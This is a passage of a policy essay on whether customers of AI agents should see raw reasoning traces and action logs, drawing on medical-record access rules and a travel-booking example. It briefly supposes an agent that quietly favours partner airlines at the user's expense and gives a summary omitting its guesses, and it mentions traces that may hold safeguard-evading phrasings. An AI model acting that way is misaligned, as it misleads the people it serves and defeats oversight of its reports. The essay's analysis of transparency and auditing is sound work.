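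A setting that patients control would suit both groups. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, describes a Dutch portal where people could choose their own delay. Most chose one day, and some later shortened it. *Don’t Worry, We’ll Call You* recommends another option, which is to prepare patients when the doctor orders the test. This preparation takes clinicians' time, but so does immediate release. *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* cites a study in which 83.8 percent of 249 practitioners who order tests reported more calls from patients after the delays ended.

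A delay of this kind would not help Joan. It is meant to let someone break bad news gently, but nobody at the travel company plans to call her about a €14 difference in fares. She would also have taken the flight before the three days were over.

### What AI companies return

Joan's travel company probably sends requests to another company's model and pays that developer by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. The developer decides what to send back, and the travel company then decides how much of that to show Joan, so it can't show her a trace the developer withheld.

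As of late 2026, three leading developers all keep the raw trace to themselves:

- Anthropic's *Thinking*, its guide for developers, explains that no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can get a summary, which a different model writes. On newer models they get no reasoning text at all unless they ask for it.
- OpenAI doesn't expose the raw trace either. It provides a summary only on request, and may require an organisation to verify itself before using summaries with the latest models.
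- Google outputs only summaries, and customers have to switch them on.

All three charge for the full hidden reasoning, however short the summary. OpenAI estimates that a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. A request can use up its whole token allowance on reasoning, in which case the customer pays but gets no answer.

Google also seems to give users only summaries of its newest models' reasoning. Google Cloud's *Pensando*, a Portuguese-language guide that covers Gemini 4, says thought summaries are available for Gemini 2.5 and later models. It also says users of Google's Agent Studio can inspect the whole thinking process, but its instructions for doing so lead to summarised steps.

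As a further option for agents, some Anthropic models can write short progress updates between tool calls, such as what they have just found and what they will do next. The model writes these updates for the person watching, but even these reach the customer only as summaries. A customer who tries to get around these limits by asking a model to include its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

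Open-weight models are different because whoever runs one receives all the text it generates. VentureBeat names DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples that appeal to businesses for this reason. If the travel company ran such a model, it would have Joan's trace and would decide, instead of the developer, whether to show it to her, but Joan would gain no new right to see it.

Action logs are much more available. Anthropic returns the name of each tool the model calls and the data to send to it. The customer's own software usually runs the tool and sends back the result, so the customer has both the request and the result. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a chronological list of steps that includes tool calls with their inputs and outputs. The travel company therefore has nearly everything it needs to give Joan her log, and the developers' concerns about traces don't justify refusing.

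People who run an agent on their own computer are better off than Joan. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna examined the session files that Anthropic's coding agent saves to disk. McCanna could log the inputs, outputs and actions, but found only an encrypted string of about 600 characters in place of the reasoning. McCanna warns readers to bear this in mind before they "promise anyone an audit trail".

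### Developers' objections and Google's reply

The loudest dispute followed Google's switch from raw traces to summaries in 2025. In *Massive Regression*, the forum thread where developers complained about the change, one developer explained that the first paragraph of a trace could show the model misreading a request, so the user could correct the request and start again. Another valued the traces because they contained blunt criticism of the user's work that the polite final answer left out.

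Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, replied that very few people read the traces in the consumer app, so summaries made it a better product. But Kilpatrick accepted the developers' case and could imagine raw traces becoming a "critical requirement" as models do more of their work while reasoning. More than a year later, Google's guides still describe access only to summaries.

Some developers also complained that they could no longer check their bills. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a 2026 forum post, a developer reports a request that produced 1,193 visible tokens and 2,298 hidden ones. The developer's outdated software didn't report the hidden tokens separately. They would roughly triple the cost of the output, so they don't obviously explain a bill that the developer put at 50 times the expected amount. A reported count helps customers budget, but they have to trust it. An outside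 auditor could check the counts without giving every customer the hidden text.

### Copying by rivals

Apart from keeping traces useful for monitoring, the clearest reason for hiding them is commercial. A competitor could collect traces and train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI deletes saved reasoning when a customer switches to another model family or organisation partway through a conversation, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation".

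Patients' access has no comparable exception, and none of the grounds for withholding that HHS discusses protects a provider's competitive position. People in medicine generally see it as a benefit if a rival clinic learns something from a good doctor's notes.

The concern is still reasonable, because a company that returned the raw trace with every response would let competitors gather training data through ordinary customer accounts. But it applies to supplying traces in bulk, and Joan wants one trace about one booking. A competitor could pose as many customers, so the company would need to limit requests and look for suspicious patterns, which is less drastic than refusing everyone. The concern is also the model developer's rather than the travel company's. The travel company doesn't sell models, and a rival could copy its own secret, the preference for partner airlines, without a trace.

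### Misuse

Anthropic writes that its summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but doesn't say there what misuse it means. It may partly mean copying. Another plausible worry is that a trace can contain dangerous material that the answer leaves out. For example, the trace might include a way to make a poison, worked out before the model refused to help, or a phrasing of the request that would have got past the model's safeguards.

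Medicine's exception for danger to life or safety fits the poison example well. A provider who relies on it must judge a particular record, and the patient still gets everything else. Anthropic already has a tool that could work in much the same way. When its system flags part of a trace as unsafe, it returns that part encrypted. A company could show most of a trace and redact the dangerous passages.

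Deciding what to withhold is harder for an AI company than for a hospital because of scale. A hospital can have a professional review the rare worrying case, but an AI company would have to rely on software to screen an enormous number of traces, and a single miss could give dangerous instructions to someone who would misuse them. That risk may justify showing only summaries by default to anonymous customers or on topics like chemistry and computer security, but it is a weak reason to hide the reasoning behind a routine task such as booking a flight.

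### Personal data and passwords

An agent with access to Joan's email might copy a password, a card number or a medical detail into its trace. Showing Joan these details reveals nothing new to her, but they could be exposed to others if she forwards the trace to a friend for advice or someone else gets into her account.

Medical notes contain a lot of sensitive information, and the usual way to protect it is to control who can open the record. Withholding notes from patients makes little sense as a way to protect their own privacy. Privacy is a better reason for Sweden's option of hiding entries about domestic violence, because someone other than the patient may be looking at the screen.

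Passwords are simpler to withhold, because nobody needs to read one to check an agent's work. Software can replace each password with a label such as "password used here" and leave the surrounding text alone. The same password should get the same label each time, so a reader can tell which login a later action depended on.

Privacy concerns apply at least as strongly to action logs as to reasoning traces, yet developers return tool calls to their customers. Developers would be inconsistent if they treated privacy as manageable in the logs but as a reason to withhold the whole reasoning trace.

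### Confusion

Many reasoning traces are hard to read. Kambhampati told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He offered the cynical explanation that OpenAI first hid its traces because people would notice how incoherent they were. After researchers recovered some companies' hidden traces in August 2026, Willison (2026) wrote in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the text was clearly never meant for people to read.

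A medical provider can't refuse a patient access on the grounds that the patient might not understand, and this precedent counts directly against the AI companies. Many patients in a study by Richwine and colleagues didn't understand, but the researchers still recommend keeping immediate access while taking patients' preferences into account.

The companies do have one good reply, which is that a confused patient can ask the doctor what a result means, while Joan has nobody to ask about a trace. If the trace doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, she could end up confident in a false explanation, which is worse than being confused.

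That is a reason to attach a warning and show a short account first, with the trace available to anyone who wants it. Kilpatrick's point that few people read traces also supports this arrangement. Low readership is hardly a reason to refuse the few who want to read them, just as it was no reason to close patients' notes.

### Material that belongs to other people

A trace or log can contain other people's information. Joan's inbox includes messages from friends, but she has already received those, so seeing them in her record does no new harm. The problem is more serious when an agent uses several people's data. If a manager's agent reads staff emails to arrange a meeting, its trace might mention that one employee has a hospital appointment.

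The medical grounds for protecting third parties apply well to this case. The employee's appointment would be removed from the trace, and the manager could still read why the agent chose Thursday.

Confidential business information is less straightforward. Suppose a partner airline told the travel company its commission rate in confidence, and the rate appears in the agent's instructions. The company has a fair case for blacking out the number, but a much weaker one for hiding that it prefers partners, because that preference is about how it treats Joan.

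The medical comparison is only of limited help here. A clinic's contract with a drug supplier wouldn't normally be in a patient's chart, so the patient wouldn't see it either. The travel company's preference, however, was in the text the agent received to do Joan's job. Even if she has no right to see the contract, the company could tell her in one line that partners get priority, and it would lose only the advantage it gets from her not knowing.

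### Arrangements between full access and none

None of these reasons justifies withholding action logs entirely, and most justify withholding traces only in narrow cases. The main exception is copying, which is a fair objection to sending out every trace automatically. Several arrangements would address that objection and still give Joan more than a summary.

| What Joan gets | The €198 fare | The guessed cause | The preference for partners |
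|---|---|---|---|
| The full action log and a summary | Yes | In part: she can see that the email gives no cause | No |
| The raw trace as well, on request | Yes | Yes | No, because her trace doesn't mention it |
| A report by an independent reader | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reader also sees the company's directions |

**A full log with a summary** is the easiest option to introduce, because the travel company already has the log. The summary would be much more useful if the company had to include every guess that ended up in a form or a payment. Someone would need to check that it did, since the current summary left those guesses out.

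Joan could ask for the raw trace once something in the log looked wrong. Requests would be few enough for the company to mask passwords and other people's details before releasing a trace, and a competitor would find this a slow way to collect training data. The company might prefer to release traces only after an incident, but then it would have to decide what counts as one, and it has an obvious interest in excluding a €14 difference. The medical rule that patients need not justify a request would avoid that argument. Limiting the number of requests would prevent most abuse.

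The travel company couldn't offer this by itself if it used one of the three developers' models. The developer would have to agree to release the trace, either to the travel company or directly to Joan.

An independent reader from outside both companies could read the log, the trace and the travel company's standing directions, then report to Joan. This reader would resemble the second professional who reviews a provider's refusal to show patients their records. The provider chooses that reviewer, but an AI company should probably not choose its own. The reader could keep trade secrets confidential and order repeat runs with and without the direction about partners, which Joan can't carry out herself.

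Investigating a single €14 complaint separately would cost far too much, so it makes more sense for a reader to examine a sample of bookings. If the company's agent handled 100,000 bookings a year and one in five customers paid €14 more because of the preference, customers would pay an extra €280,000 a year in total. Each customer would see only one slightly odd flight, but a reader could detect the pattern in a few thousand bookings.

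**Retention periods.** Access on request fails if the company has already deleted the record. The airline might take two months to review Joan's claim and then reject it because the real cause was a strike. If the company kept traces for only 30 days, as UCSF Health does with recordings of visits, the trace showing that the agent guessed would be gone by then. The EU's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems would leave more time for a dispute like hers.

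The log and the trace don't need to be kept for the same length of time. The log records payments and claims, so Joan may want it for as long as she keeps her receipts. The trace contains more stray remarks and personal details, which is a reason to delete it sooner, provided that a complaint puts deletion on hold.

Companies could keep traces without leaving them open to view, because the developers already return the hidden reasoning in encrypted form so that a model can resume its work later. Anthropic describes its version as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and uses it to verify that the text came from its model. The travel company could store that copy with the log and ask the developer to decrypt it if Joan disputed the booking. The developer would have to remain able to decrypt it for the whole period and agree in advance to do so, even when the trace might embarrass one of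 its customers.
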